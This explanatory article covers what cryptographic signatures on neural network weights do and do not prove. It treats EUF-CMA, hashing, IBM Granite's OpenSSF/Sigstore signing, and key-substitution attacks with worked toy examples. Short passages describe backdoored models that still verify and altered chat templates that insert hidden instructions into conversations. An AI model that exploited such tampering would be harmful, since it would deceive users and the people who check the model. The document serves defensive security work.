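# What a digital signature proves about a neural network's weights after copying, quantisation and fine-tuning

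## What unforgeability guarantees, and about what

A digital signature is a short piece of data that accompanies a file. The signer computes it with a private key, a large secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits both the file and the key. Software publishers have signed their releases for decades, and some AI developers now sign their models' *weights*, the numbers, often billions of them, that a neural network learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers store the weights in one or more files, and anyone who has the files can run the model.

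People usually modify published weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from existing weights, for instance to make a general model better at programming. It slightly changes many or all of the weights. A variant that takes less compute keeps the existing weights fixed and trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights used alongside them. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a layer with weight matrix $W$ computes with $W + BA$ instead, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. *Quantisation* stores the weights at lower numerical precision. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a model with 7 billion weights shrinks from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5 and runs on cheaper hardware. A model made by altering another model's weights is a *descendant* of that model, which is its *ancestor*.

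Cryptographers give "unforgeable" a narrower meaning than it has in everyday use, and whether a signature on the ancestor model helps a user of the descendant depends on that meaning.

### The forgery game

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Key generation randomly generates a public key $pk$, which the signer publishes, and a matching private key $sk$, which the signer keeps secret. Signing takes $sk$ and a message $m$, which can be any string of bytes, and outputs a signature $\sigma$. Verification takes $pk$, $m$ and $\sigma$ and outputs "accept" or "reject". The scheme must be correct, meaning that verification accepts every signature that the signing algorithm made with the matching private key.

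Correctness alone is worth little, since a verifier that accepts everything is correct too. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest supplied the missing half in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988). Their definition has become the standard one, and cryptographers usually present it as a game between a challenger and an adversary:

1. The challenger runs key generation, keeps $sk$, and hands $pk$ to the adversary.
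2. The adversary sends a message $m_1$ of its choice, and the challenger returns a valid signature on it. Having seen that signature, the adversary picks $m_2$, and so on, for as many messages as it has time for. Cryptographers call the challenger in this role a *signing oracle*.
3. The adversary outputs a message $m^*$ and a signature $\sigma^*$.
4. The adversary wins if verification accepts $\sigma^*$ on $m^*$ and $m^*$ is not one of the messages it sent in step 2.

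A scheme is *existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack*, or EUF-CMA, if no efficient adversary wins with more than negligible probability. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key; "negligible" means that the probability shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. In practice people quote a number instead: a scheme with 128 bits of security should take about $2^{128}$ steps to break.)

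The definition favours the adversary in two ways. First, a forgery on any new message counts, even a useless one, which is what "existential" means here. A scheme therefore fails the definition if someone can forge signatures only on random bytes, even though such forgeries would pose little danger to users of AI models, because a model made of random bytes outputs nonsense. Second, the adversary may have any other messages signed first. This can happen in practice, since a company whose server signs every fine-tuned model that its customers upload is running a signing oracle.

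For weights, the word "new" in the last step matters most, because a file that differs from a signed file in one bit is as new as an unrelated one. If a scheme's signatures still verified after somebody quantised or fine-tuned the weights, an adversary could ask for a signature on the original weights, alter them, submit the altered weights with the same signature and win. EUF-CMA therefore requires that signatures fail to survive alteration, and better engineering cannot change that. Cryptographers have designed signatures that survive chosen computations, but they had to write a different security definition for them.

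The only change in a stricter version of the game, *strong unforgeability*, is that the adversary also wins by producing another signature on a message that the challenger did sign, as long as the challenger did not hand out that pair $(m^*, \sigma^*)$. A flaw in Forge, a JavaScript cryptography library, shows the difference. A signature in Ed25519, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, contains a number $S$, and adding multiples of a fixed constant $L$ to $S$ does not affect the verification equation. The specification therefore requires verifiers to reject any $S$ that is not smaller than $L$. Forge left out that check, according to GitHub's *GHSA-Q67F-28XG-22RW* (2026), so anyone could add $L$ to the $S$ in a valid signature and get a different signature that Forge also accepted. The advisory calls this signature forgery, but it is not forgery under the 1988 definition, because the key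 holder did sign the message.

ECDSA, the other common elliptic-curve scheme, has the same property by design. If $(r, s)$ is a valid signature, then so is $(r, n - s)$, where $n$ is the size of the group. This matters for software that uses signatures as unique labels, for example to detect duplicates or replayed requests. Plain EUF-CMA is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the key holder signed a given set of weights.

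### Hashing before signing

Signing algorithms work on short inputs, but weights run to gigabytes, so signers first apply a *cryptographic hash function*. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit *digest*. The same file always gives the same digest. SHA-256 is also considered *collision resistant*, meaning that nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same digest. Trying files at random until two match takes about $2^{128}$ attempts. The signer then signs the digest $H(m)$ instead of the file $m$. If a model is spread over several files, the signer signs a list of the files and their digests.

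The argument that this shortcut costs almost nothing is brief. Suppose that an adversary wins the forgery game against the combined scheme, after asking for signatures on $m_1, \dots, m_q$, with a valid signature on a new message $m^*$. Either $H(m^*)$ equals one of the digests $H(m_1), \dots, H(m_q)$ or it doesn't. If it does, the adversary has found two different messages with the same digest, which is a collision. If it doesn't, the adversary has a valid signature on a digest that the signer never signed, which is a forgery against the underlying scheme. There is no other case, so

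$$\Pr[\text{forgery, combined}] \le \Pr[\text{collision in } H] + \Pr[\text{forgery, underlying scheme}].$$

The bound requires full collision resistance because the signing oracle lets an attacker choose which files are signed. The attacker can prepare two files with the same digest, one harmless and one not, and submit the harmless one. This is easier than matching a digest that already exists, so a hash function that only makes such matching difficult is not enough. A dishonest publisher could also prepare two such files and later swap them under a signature that still verifies.

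### A model with four weights

A toy model small enough to check by hand illustrates all of this. It multiplies four inputs by the weights 0.75, 0.5, −0.25 and 1.0, and adds the results. In 16-bit floating point, a common format for weights, these are stored as bit patterns that, read as integers, are 14848, 14336, 46080 and 15360.

If the last bit of the first weight flips, the integer becomes 14849 and the weight becomes 0.75048828125. When all four inputs are 1, this changes the model's output from 2 to about 2.0005.

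SHA-256 is too long to work by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that starts from 0. For each stored integer, the hash adds the integer to the running value, squares the sum, adds 1, and keeps the last three digits.

| Weight | Stored integer | Running value, signed file | Running value, altered file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 (altered: 0.75048828125) | 14848 (altered: 14849) | 105 | 802 |
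| 0.5 | 14336 | 482 | 45 |
| −0.25 | 46080 | 845 | 626 |
| 1.0 | 15360 | **26** | **197** |

The signer uses RSA. The public key is a number $N$, the product of two secret primes, together with an exponent $e$. The private key is a second exponent $d$, chosen so that raising to the power $d$ modulo $N$ reverses raising to the power $e$. For example, if $N = 61 \times 53 = 3233$, $e = 17$ and $d = 413$, the signature on digest 26 is $26^{413} \bmod 3233 = 628$. A verifier who knows only 3233 and 17 computes $628^{17} \bmod 3233 = 26$, hashes the file, and accepts because the hash is also 26. The altered file hashes to 197, while the signature still yields 26, so the verifier rejects it as it would a file of random numbers, even though the model behaves almost exactly as before.

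The toy hash is weak because it depends only on the last three digits of each stored integer. Replacing 14848 with 15848 therefore leaves the digest at 26. As a 16-bit weight, 15848 means 1.4765625. A model with that first weight outputs about 2.73 where the signed one outputs 2, yet the signature 628 still verifies, without anyone using or breaking the RSA key. This is the collision case of the argument above, and it shows that the guarantee is no stronger than the hash.

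### What a passed check supports

If the hash and the signature scheme are sound, a successful check supports only the conclusion that the holder of this private key signed these bytes. That conclusion depends on conditions that the verifier cannot test by running the check again.

The guarantee applies only while the private key is secret, because in the game only the challenger has it. Nobody can distinguish a thief's signatures from the owner's by examining them, since both are made with the same key. Nor can anyone tell from a signature that an employee signed the wrong file, or that a build server signed whatever arrived in a certain folder.

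The verifier also needs the right public key. If the key came from the same download page as the file, a valid ECDSA signature can be evidence of nothing, because anyone can construct a key under which an existing signature verifies on any chosen file. Given a signature $(r, s)$, let $R$ be a point on the curve whose horizontal coordinate is $r$, let $h$ be the digest of the chosen file, and let $G$ be the curve's fixed base point. The signature will verify on that file under the public key $Q = r^{-1}(sR - hG)$, which anyone can compute without knowing a private key for it. Verification is therefore meaningful only if the verifier has reason to connect the key with a person or an organisation. Identity certificates are used to make that connection.

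Finally, the mathematical problem behind the scheme has to be hard. Security proofs for signatures show only that an efficient way to forge them would give an efficient way to solve a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. For RSA, that problem is closely related to factoring $N$, and for ECDSA it is the discrete logarithm on an elliptic curve. Results from late 2026 have made the hardness of these problems harder to take for granted.

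### How hard the hard problems are

Forgers can exploit the fact that multiplying the RSA signatures on two values gives the signature on their product, since $a^d \cdot b^d = (ab)^d$ modulo $N$. An attacker who can get chosen values signed *without hashing* may collect many such signatures and later combine them into a signature on a value the signer never saw. In September 2026 a research group did this against a 1024-bit key, a size long since deprecated, without recovering the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* adds that the technique lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

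In November Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers from the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria, used two AI agents to repeat the attack on the same key. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest press account in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. Forging one signature took the equivalent of 391 years on a single processor core, down from 1,380 in September, and the agents finished in under four days instead of five months. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 distributed experiments. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation of the computation, not from a new way of breaking RSA. Factoring the same key outright would take between 500,000 and a million core-years, so the forgery took at least a thousand times less computation.

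To achieve that saving, the attacker needs about 4 billion answers from the signing device before choosing what to forge. At a thousand signatures per second, that takes a month and a half of continuous querying. DeepMind's run used a software stand-in for the device and a test problem with a known answer. The attack as described does not apply if the device hashes the message itself, because the attacker then no longer controls the number that goes into the RSA operation. For SHA-256 digests, DeepMind estimated that its method improves on the previous algorithm about 1,600-fold, but nobody has run it on such digests at realistic key sizes.

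A second DeepMind result is an algorithm for factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk, which nobody has implemented yet. After a preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, each further key is calculated to need about 30 times less. The largest number factored in these reports is an 896-bit challenge number, which Stephen Weis factored in September using Anthropic's Claude, in ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

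A developer who hashes a model on its own machine and signs the digest with a modern RSA key is therefore well outside the reach of these attacks. A service that signs raw values submitted by strangers is more exposed, whatever the values represent.

ECDSA on the curve P-256 gives more cause for concern. DeepMind's RSA results have no bearing on it. An ECDSA private key is a number $d$ and the public key is the point $dG$. Recovering $d$ from $dG$ should take about $2^{128}$ steps, but that figure is now in doubt. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that on 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the National Security Agency's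 accompanying advice that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the one behind Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed.

The next day Google announced that from March 2027 its Chrome browser will show a full-page warning for websites whose certificates depend on an authority that signs with P-256. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that Google gave no reason for singling out that curve. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, is also moving away from P-256. Its cryptographers, quoted in the blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), wrote that nobody had told them what the discoveries were. They assume a substantial advance against at least one widely used system, possibly an "immediate but narrow threat" from well-equipped states to valuable targets.

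Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) concedes that no public paper explains what is wrong with the curve, and nobody has publicly shown a forged P-256 signature. Still, browser makers do not lightly stop accepting websites' certificates at three and a half months' notice. For now, a P-256 signature probably remains good evidence against ordinary attackers, but doubtful evidence against a state that badly wants to pass off a model as somebody else's.

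ML-DSA, the signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers, rests on problems about structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and appears safer. Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm against those problems on 30 November. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that a panel of outside cryptographers estimated the algorithm would need far more than $2^{1000}$ operations even against the weakest versions of the standards, and found no new attack for conventional computers. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic still ranks ML-DSA among the strongest algorithms available but says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Experience with HAWK, a candidate for a later signature standard, gives that caution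 some support. HAWK had already reached the third round of its competition when an Anthropic researcher working with an AI model found an attack that halves its effective key size, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. This usually means that an attack that would have taken $2^{k}$ steps now takes about $2^{k/2}$.

Breaking a signature scheme would also undermine signatures that already exist. Once forging is feasible, a verifier cannot tell a genuine signature from 2025 from a 2028 forgery with a false date unless there is separate proof of when the genuine one was made, such as an entry in a public log. Weights stay in circulation for years, so a publisher who wants a signature to remain trustworthy has reason to sign with two schemes that rest on different mathematics. The panel that reviewed Anthropic's result gave the same advice for cryptography in general.

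### What does not follow from a passed check

If all the conditions hold, the verifier knows only that the key holder signed these bytes.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer trained the model. Signing takes only a file and a key, and the algorithm runs the same way whether the signer trained the weights or downloaded them. Nor does a valid signature prove that nobody else has signed the same file. The forgery game concerns one public key, so an adversary who signs the victim's message with its own key has not won the game. Anyone can do this with any public set of weights.

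A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. If a developer signs a model with a hidden backdoor, the signature verifies as it would for any other model. The signature does tie the file to somebody who may have a reputation to lose. If the developer or others have published test results for that exact file, it also lets the user rely on them.

Most people use a model through a website or an API and do not hold its weights. They can verify the signature on a file that the operator points to, but this does not show which file the operator's servers have loaded.

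### Why a failed check shows less than a passed one

Only acceptance is an informative outcome of a signature check, although people often treat rejection as informative too. EUF-CMA guarantees that if the key holder did not sign these bytes, verification will almost certainly not accept them, so acceptance shows that the key holder signed them. The guarantee gives a verifier no information about where a rejected file came from.

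Put in terms of probability, let $D$ be the hypothesis that somebody made the file by altering signed weights, and $U$ the hypothesis that the file has nothing to do with the signer. The verifier tries the original signature on it, and it fails. Then

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{fail} \mid D]}{\Pr[\text{fail} \mid U]} \approx \frac{1}{1} = 1,$$

and by Bayes' rule a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds between $D$ and $U$ where they were. The only hypothesis that a failure rules out is that the file is an exact copy of the signed one, and even that inference assumes that the verifier has the right key and an undamaged signature.

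Comparing digests doesn't show how much the weights changed either. In the toy example, a small change to one weight changed the digest from 26 to 197, but the size of that gap is unrelated to the size of the change. With SHA-256, flipping one bit of the input changes about half of the 256 output bits on average, and so does replacing the whole file. A digest that revealed how close two files are would be a poor choice for signing.

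Some edits to a file change its digest but not the model's weights. If somebody saves the four toy weights with the two bytes of each number in the opposite order, as many computers do, the digest changes but every weight keeps its value. Converting a file to another format or editing a line of its metadata has the same effect. So a check can fail even when the model gives identical answers to every question.

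An adapter leaves the base file unchanged, so the file's signature still verifies, but the model that the user talks to computes with $W + BA$ and may behave quite differently from the one the developer signed. If somebody then merges the adapter into the base by writing $W + BA$ to a new file, the check fails, although the merged model is the same as the adapted one up to rounding. The check tests only the bytes of one file, so its result doesn't track the model's behaviour or ancestry in either case.

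A company that fine-tunes a signed model cannot use the original signature to authenticate the result, because the signature does not verify against the changed weights. That failed check is also not evidence that the company built its model from scratch.

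## A signed release: IBM Granite and the OpenSSF format

IBM released its Granite 4.0 language models in October 2025 on Hugging Face, a public site for downloading models. IBM signs every version of Granite 4.0 published there, according to its article *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. The signature is a small file, model.sig, stored next to the weights. It uses the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which engineers from Google, NVIDIA, the security firm HiddenLayer and others developed in a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A user who checks the file learns which account or certificate holder signed the model, provided that several other parties have done their jobs.

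### One signature for a folder of files

A released model is a folder. Besides the weights, it holds a configuration file that describes the network's architecture, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model processes, and usually a chat template that arranges a conversation into one long input. If IBM signed each file separately, somebody could combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another and every signature would still verify, a weakness that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. OMS covers the whole folder with one signature. The signing program works as follows:

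1. It hashes every file in the folder.
2. It writes a *manifest*, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. It places the manifest in an *in-toto statement*, a standard format for claims about software. A label marks the claim as a model signature, and there is room for further information, such as a description of the model.
4. It signs the statement and packs statement and signature together in an envelope (the format is called DSSE, for Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
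5. It adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as one separate file.

The signature is in its own file, so the program doesn't have to modify the weights or understand their format. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this design because storing the signature inside the model file would mean adapting every model format separately.

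To verify a release, the program checks the signature on the statement, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the signed list, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). In the forgery game, the signed message is the statement, which represents the weights only by their digests.

A failed check is somewhat more informative with a manifest than with a single digest for the whole folder. If only the configuration file differs, the signature on the statement is still valid and every other line still matches, so the user has good evidence that the weights are the ones the signer listed. Since version 1.1.0, the program's error messages have included details of the mismatch, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. But when a quantised weight file fails the check, the mismatch, like any other, doesn't show whether the file was made from the signed weights.

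Hashing accounts for most of the running time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured hashing times of up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights. At that rate, hashing 30 billion 16-bit weights would take about four minutes, assuming GPT2-XL's weights are 32-bit. The OMS program can shorten this by splitting large files and hashing the pieces in parallel.

### A key, a certificate or a login

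OMS leaves open how the signer connects a key with a name, and the program supports three ways.

The simplest signing method uses a bare key. The signer generates a key pair and publishes the public key, and users have to find out for themselves whose it is. The example in the program's documentation generates an ECDSA key on the curve P-256, so the unconfirmed doubts about that curve also apply to signatures made with such a key.

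A signer can also use a certificate, a document that links the signer's name to the signer's public key. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that verifies identities, signs the certificate. Users need only the authority's *root certificate* to check any certificate it has issued. The signer still has to keep the private key secret for as long as the certificate is valid, often a year or more.

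Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free signing service, does away with the long-lived key. A signer logs in, and the login becomes a certificate:

1. The signer logs in to an *identity provider*, such as Google, GitHub, Microsoft or a company's own login service. The provider returns a token, a short signed message confirming that this person controls this account.
2. The signing program generates a new key pair in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, together with a signature on the account name in the token. That signature proves that the program holds the matching private key, according to Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*.
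3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the account to the public key. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, as Sigstore's *Fulcio* specifies, and Fulcio also enters it in a public log.
4. The program signs the statement and sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log. Rekor returns a signed timestamp.
5. The program discards the private key.

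Somebody who downloads the model a year later can still verify the signature, even though the certificate expires after ten minutes. The certificate only has to have been valid at the moment of signing, which Rekor's timestamp records. Sigstore's *Overview* lists the remaining checks: the signature must match the public key in the certificate, the account in the certificate must be the one the user expects, and the certificate must come from Fulcio.

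Rekor is a *transparency log*, a public record that accepts new entries but from which nobody can quietly remove old ones. It organises the entries in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the resulting digests in pairs, and so on until a single digest remains at the top. Any change to an old entry changes the top digest, which Rekor signs at regular intervals and which outsiders can save and compare. The tree also keeps proofs short, so Rekor needs to supply only about 30 digests to show that a log of a billion entries contains a certain signature.

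Discarding the key prevents anyone from stealing it later. It also limits the damage if an attacker later computes the private key from the public one, because a new signature would reach the log long after the certificate had expired. This protection fails if the attacker can also forge the signatures of Fulcio or Rekor, whose keys last much longer.

### Checking a Granite model

IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives separate instructions for older and newer models. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, the user first downloads the complete weight files with Git LFS, an extension for large files. An ordinary download through Git can leave short text placeholders where the weights should be, and the check would then fail on an honest copy. The user next installs version 1.1.1 of the model-signing program and runs it on the folder with four pieces of information:

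- the signature file, model.sig;
- the paths to ignore, which are Git's own bookkeeping files;
- the expected identity, Granite.Preview@ibm.com;
- the expected identity provider, which is IBM's own login service.

The program needs the provider as well as the address because a user can trust the address only as far as they trust the provider that confirms it. If the check succeeds, the user knows that somebody logged in to IBM's service as Granite.Preview@ibm.com and signed a manifest that matches these files.

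IBM's own descriptions suggest that its signatures prove more than they do. The company says they can be used "to verify IBM model provenance". CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims, that a model has a certain digest, from provenance claims, about the process and inputs that produced it. A manifest of digests makes only an integrity claim. IBM's name on it is good reason to believe that IBM released the files, but any account holder could sign the same manifest under their own name. In Red Hat's tutorial, readers download IBM's Granite 3.2 and sign it with their own login, and the check succeeds under their name. IBM's launch announcement for Granite 4.0 also said that ISO certification and cryptographic signatures confirm the models' adherence to best practices in security, governance and transparency. A signature cannot confirm that, though an audit might.

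In April 2026 IBM still gave only the Sigstore instructions, but it has since switched to a conventional certificate from DigiCert, a certificate authority, for Granite 5.0 and later. The user downloads DigiCert's root certificate and runs the program with an option that prints the *fingerprint*, or digest, of each certificate. IBM lists three fingerprints that must appear, presumably those of DigiCert's root, an intermediate certificate and IBM's own signing certificate.

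Users could easily skip comparing the printed fingerprints with IBM's list, but only this step connects the signature with IBM. The new command includes no expected name or address, and DigiCert issues certificates to many customers, so the success message shows only that someone with a suitable certificate under that root signed the folder. An attacker with such a certificate could sign an altered Granite model, and the program would print the same message. A script that checks only whether the program succeeded would therefore accept the altered model.

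The switch to an ordinary certificate also means that new signatures are not recorded in the Rekor log. IBM therefore cannot search there for signatures it did not make, and users have no independent record of when IBM signed, but they no longer depend on Sigstore's services. IBM still calls model signing "an experimental feature" that may change in incompatible ways.

### What the check catches

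With the default settings, the check fails if anyone has changed a single weight, an entry in the tokenizer or a word in the chat template, as long as the signer included those files. It also fails if one of the signed files is missing. In Red Hat's tutorial, for example, the reader deletes the signed Granite model's configuration file, and the program reports a mismatch.

The smaller files need this protection as much as the weights do, because a changed template can insert hidden instructions into every conversation. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that publishers often leave templates outside the signature, and that signing and checking the whole folder would block the attack it describes.

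Two options can reopen the gap. One is ignore_unsigned_files, introduced in version 1.1.0, which makes the program accept files that are not in the manifest. Suppose the signed template is part of a tokenizer file and an attacker adds a separate template file to the folder. The unlisted file would normally make the check fail, but with this option the check passes. If the software that loads the model gives priority to the separate file, it will use the attacker's template. The option has legitimate uses, such as letting a user keep notes in the same folder, but it is risky in any folder from which software loads files automatically.

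The other option lets the signer leave paths out of the manifest. Since version 1.1.0, the signature file records the omitted paths, and the program skips them automatically during verification. Anyone can change those files without affecting the result, so a careful user should read the list. The signature file itself must be omitted because it cannot contain its own digest. Project contributor ralphbean (2025) has proposed leaving out all signature and attestation files by default, so that people can later add signed statements about a model without invalidating the original signature.

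NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing each model just before publication, which protects it only from then on. If an employee altered the weights after training but before signing, the signature covers the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication.

A file that passes the check after download may also change on disk later. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking a model every time a machine loads it, and cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. Their system computes the digests on the graphics processor that will run the model, up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor.

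All of this assumes that the verification program works. Version 1.0 of the command-line tool had a bug that made it report success even after a check had failed, so any automated process that relied on that report would have accepted altered models. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### Whom the user relies on

For models signed through Sigstore, Sigstore's *Threat Model* analyses what an attacker could do after taking over each of the parties involved.

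| Party taken over | What the attacker could do | How others might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signer's account | Sign as that account | The owner finds an unexpected entry in the logs |
| Identity provider | Sign as any account at that provider | The owners find unexpected entries |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates for any account at any provider | The owners find unexpected certificates |
| Rekor | Make a signature with an expired certificate look valid, or deny that a real one exists | Outsiders who keep copies of the log find a discrepancy |

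For Granite 4.2 and earlier, IBM controls both the account and the identity provider. An intruder in IBM's login service could therefore sign as Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and no outside company would prevent it. Anyone relying on IBM to vouch for the files has to trust IBM anyway, so this arrangement seems reasonable.

The logs help people discover misuse but do not prevent it. A user who checks a thief's signature an hour after the theft will see a success message. Sigstore's *Security model* leaves it to account owners to watch for certificates issued in their names, and warns that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor may go unnoticed if no third party monitors the logs. Monitoring can also expose insiders. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of an employee who releases a model as if the company had signed it.

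Users also need authentic copies of Fulcio's and Rekor's public keys. Sigstore distributes them under master keys held by five people at different companies and universities. Changing the top-level keys requires three of the five. An attacker who gained control of that process could impersonate every Sigstore service.

None of these parties can supply the right identity to look for. Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* advises users to search for it in the project's README file, documentation or website. The README is a poor choice if it came with the download, because an attacker who uploads an altered Granite model can sign it from a Google account and name that account in the README. The check will then succeed for every user who follows the README. IBM publishes its identity and fingerprints on its own website while the models are on Hugging Face, so an attacker would have to tamper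 with both.

NVIDIA's instructions offer less separation, because users download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking it from services of the same catalogue. Someone who controlled all of those services could replace all three with a consistent set. A user could detect this by comparing the downloaded certificate with a copy saved earlier or obtained from another source.

### Who signs and who checks

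NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue in March 2025, shortly before the program had a stable release. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 on 4 April. On 25 June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format as a standard that other programs could implement. Version 1.1.1 of the program, which IBM's instructions require, followed on 10 October.

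Everything NVIDIA publishes in the catalogue carries a signature, whether or not NVIDIA trained the model. For example, NVIDIA illustrates the catalogue's "Signed" badge with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA released that copy, but users have to rely on the description to learn who trained the weights.

OpenSSF describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signs models when their authors upload them. This would quickly make signed models more common, but a signature made at upload doesn't show what happened to the weights beforehand.

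There seems to be no public count for 2025 or 2026 of how many models on open hubs are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three software registries, but before OMS existed. Hugging Face (2026) reports more than 2 million public models, so even if IBM and NVIDIA signed all of theirs, their models would be a very small share of the total.

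In July 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* reported that producers had begun to sign models in earnest, but that operators still had to set up verification by hand for when their servers downloaded them. An add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, can automate this verification. According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, the add-on checks the model before a program starts and blocks the program if the check fails. Red Hat includes it in a commercial product. Operators must still enter the expected signer and label each program that needs the check, because programs without the label start without having their weights checked.

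## The same weights under another name

A server needs to reject weights signed by anyone other than the expected signer, because anyone who can download a model can delete its signature file, sign the same weights with their own key and publish them under a new name. This involves no forgery, and both signatures are valid.

### Two keys, one file

The toy file with four weights from the first section has the digest 26. Its developer signed it with the key $N = 3233$, $e = 17$, and the signature is 628. A copier generates another key pair from the primes 43 and 59, with $N = 2537$, $e = 13$ and the private exponent 937. The copier throws 628 away and computes $26^{937} \bmod 2537 = 374$. A verifier who holds the copier's public key computes $374^{13} \bmod 2537 = 26$, hashes the file, gets 26 again and accepts.

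The signature 374 is not a forgery, because checking it with the developer's key yields 1370 instead of 26. No better definition could forbid what the copier did, because a correct scheme has to accept every signature made with a private key on any message, and the copier has both a private key and the message.

With the OMS format, someone who has only the small signature file can sign the manifest inside it, and the new signature will verify for anyone who has the weights. So a valid signature is not evidence that the signer ever had the model.

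### Keys made to fit an existing signature

Fitting a new key to an existing signature, as in the ECDSA example in the first section, is called a *key-substitution attack*. For RSA, the attacker has to find a modulus $N'$ and an exponent $e'$ such that $\sigma^{e'} \equiv h \pmod{N'}$, where $\sigma$ is the existing signature and $h$ is the digest.

The attacker first chooses two primes, 29 and 107, whose product $N'$ is 3103. Raising 628 to the power $e'$ gives 26 modulo 29 if $e'$ leaves remainder 27 when divided by 28, and 26 modulo 107 if $e'$ leaves remainder 69 when divided by 106. The number 811 satisfies both conditions. Because the attacker knows the primes, they can also compute the matching private exponent, 699, and sign other files with it.

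| Who | Public key $(N, e)$ | Signature on digest 26 | Origin of the signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | (3233, 17) | 628 | Made with the developer's private key |
| Copier | (2537, 13) | 374 | Made with the copier's private key |
| Key substituter | (3103, 811) | 628 | Taken from the developer |

At realistic key sizes, finding $e'$ requires solving a discrete-logarithm problem, which is normally infeasible. But the attacker can make it easy by choosing primes where $p - 1$ has only small factors. Verifiers can make the attack much harder by accepting only the usual exponent, 65537.

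Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority for websites, faced this problem in 2015. An early version of its protocol asked a website's owner to sign a challenge and place the signature on the site. As Wong explains on the blog Cryptologie, an attacker could then build a new RSA key that fitted the same signature and register that key with Let's Encrypt. The authority would find a matching signature on the site and treat the attacker as the site's owner.

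A verifier normally trusts a key and therefore trusts the data it signed. Let's Encrypt instead trusted the data, because it was on the right website, and inferred that it could trust the key. Pornin and Stern (2005), in *Digital Signatures Do Not Guarantee Exclusive Ownership*, showed that RSA and DSS, the American standard of the time, do not support that inference. The same mistake could arise in a dispute about a model. If a signature has been on a public web page since 2024, somebody might produce a new key that verifies it and claim to be the original signer. A certificate issued and logged at the time of signing would expose the claim, since it names the original key.

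The missing property is *exclusive ownership*. Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021), in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*, describe it as meaning that a signature verifies under only one public key. In the strongest version, no efficient adversary can find a signature that verifies under two different public keys, on the same message or on different ones, even if the adversary chooses the messages and generates both keys.

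Designers can add the property with little overhead. The signer hashes the message together with the public key, signs the digest, and appends the digest to the signature. If the same signature verified under two keys, the appended digest would have to equal both $H(m_1, pk_1)$ and $H(m_2, pk_2)$ with $pk_1 \neq pk_2$, which is a collision in the hash function. Cremers and colleagues list schemes that need no such addition, including Dilithium, which later became the ML-DSA standard, and the Ed25519 implementation in the software library LibSodium.

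Exclusive ownership would remove the last row of the table but not the copier's row, because 374 is a new signature and can belong to only one key. Cremers and colleagues also define *non re-signability*, which guarantees that nobody can turn a signature on an unknown message into a signature on that message under another key. This sounds closer to what a model developer wants, but it doesn't apply to published weights because they are known.

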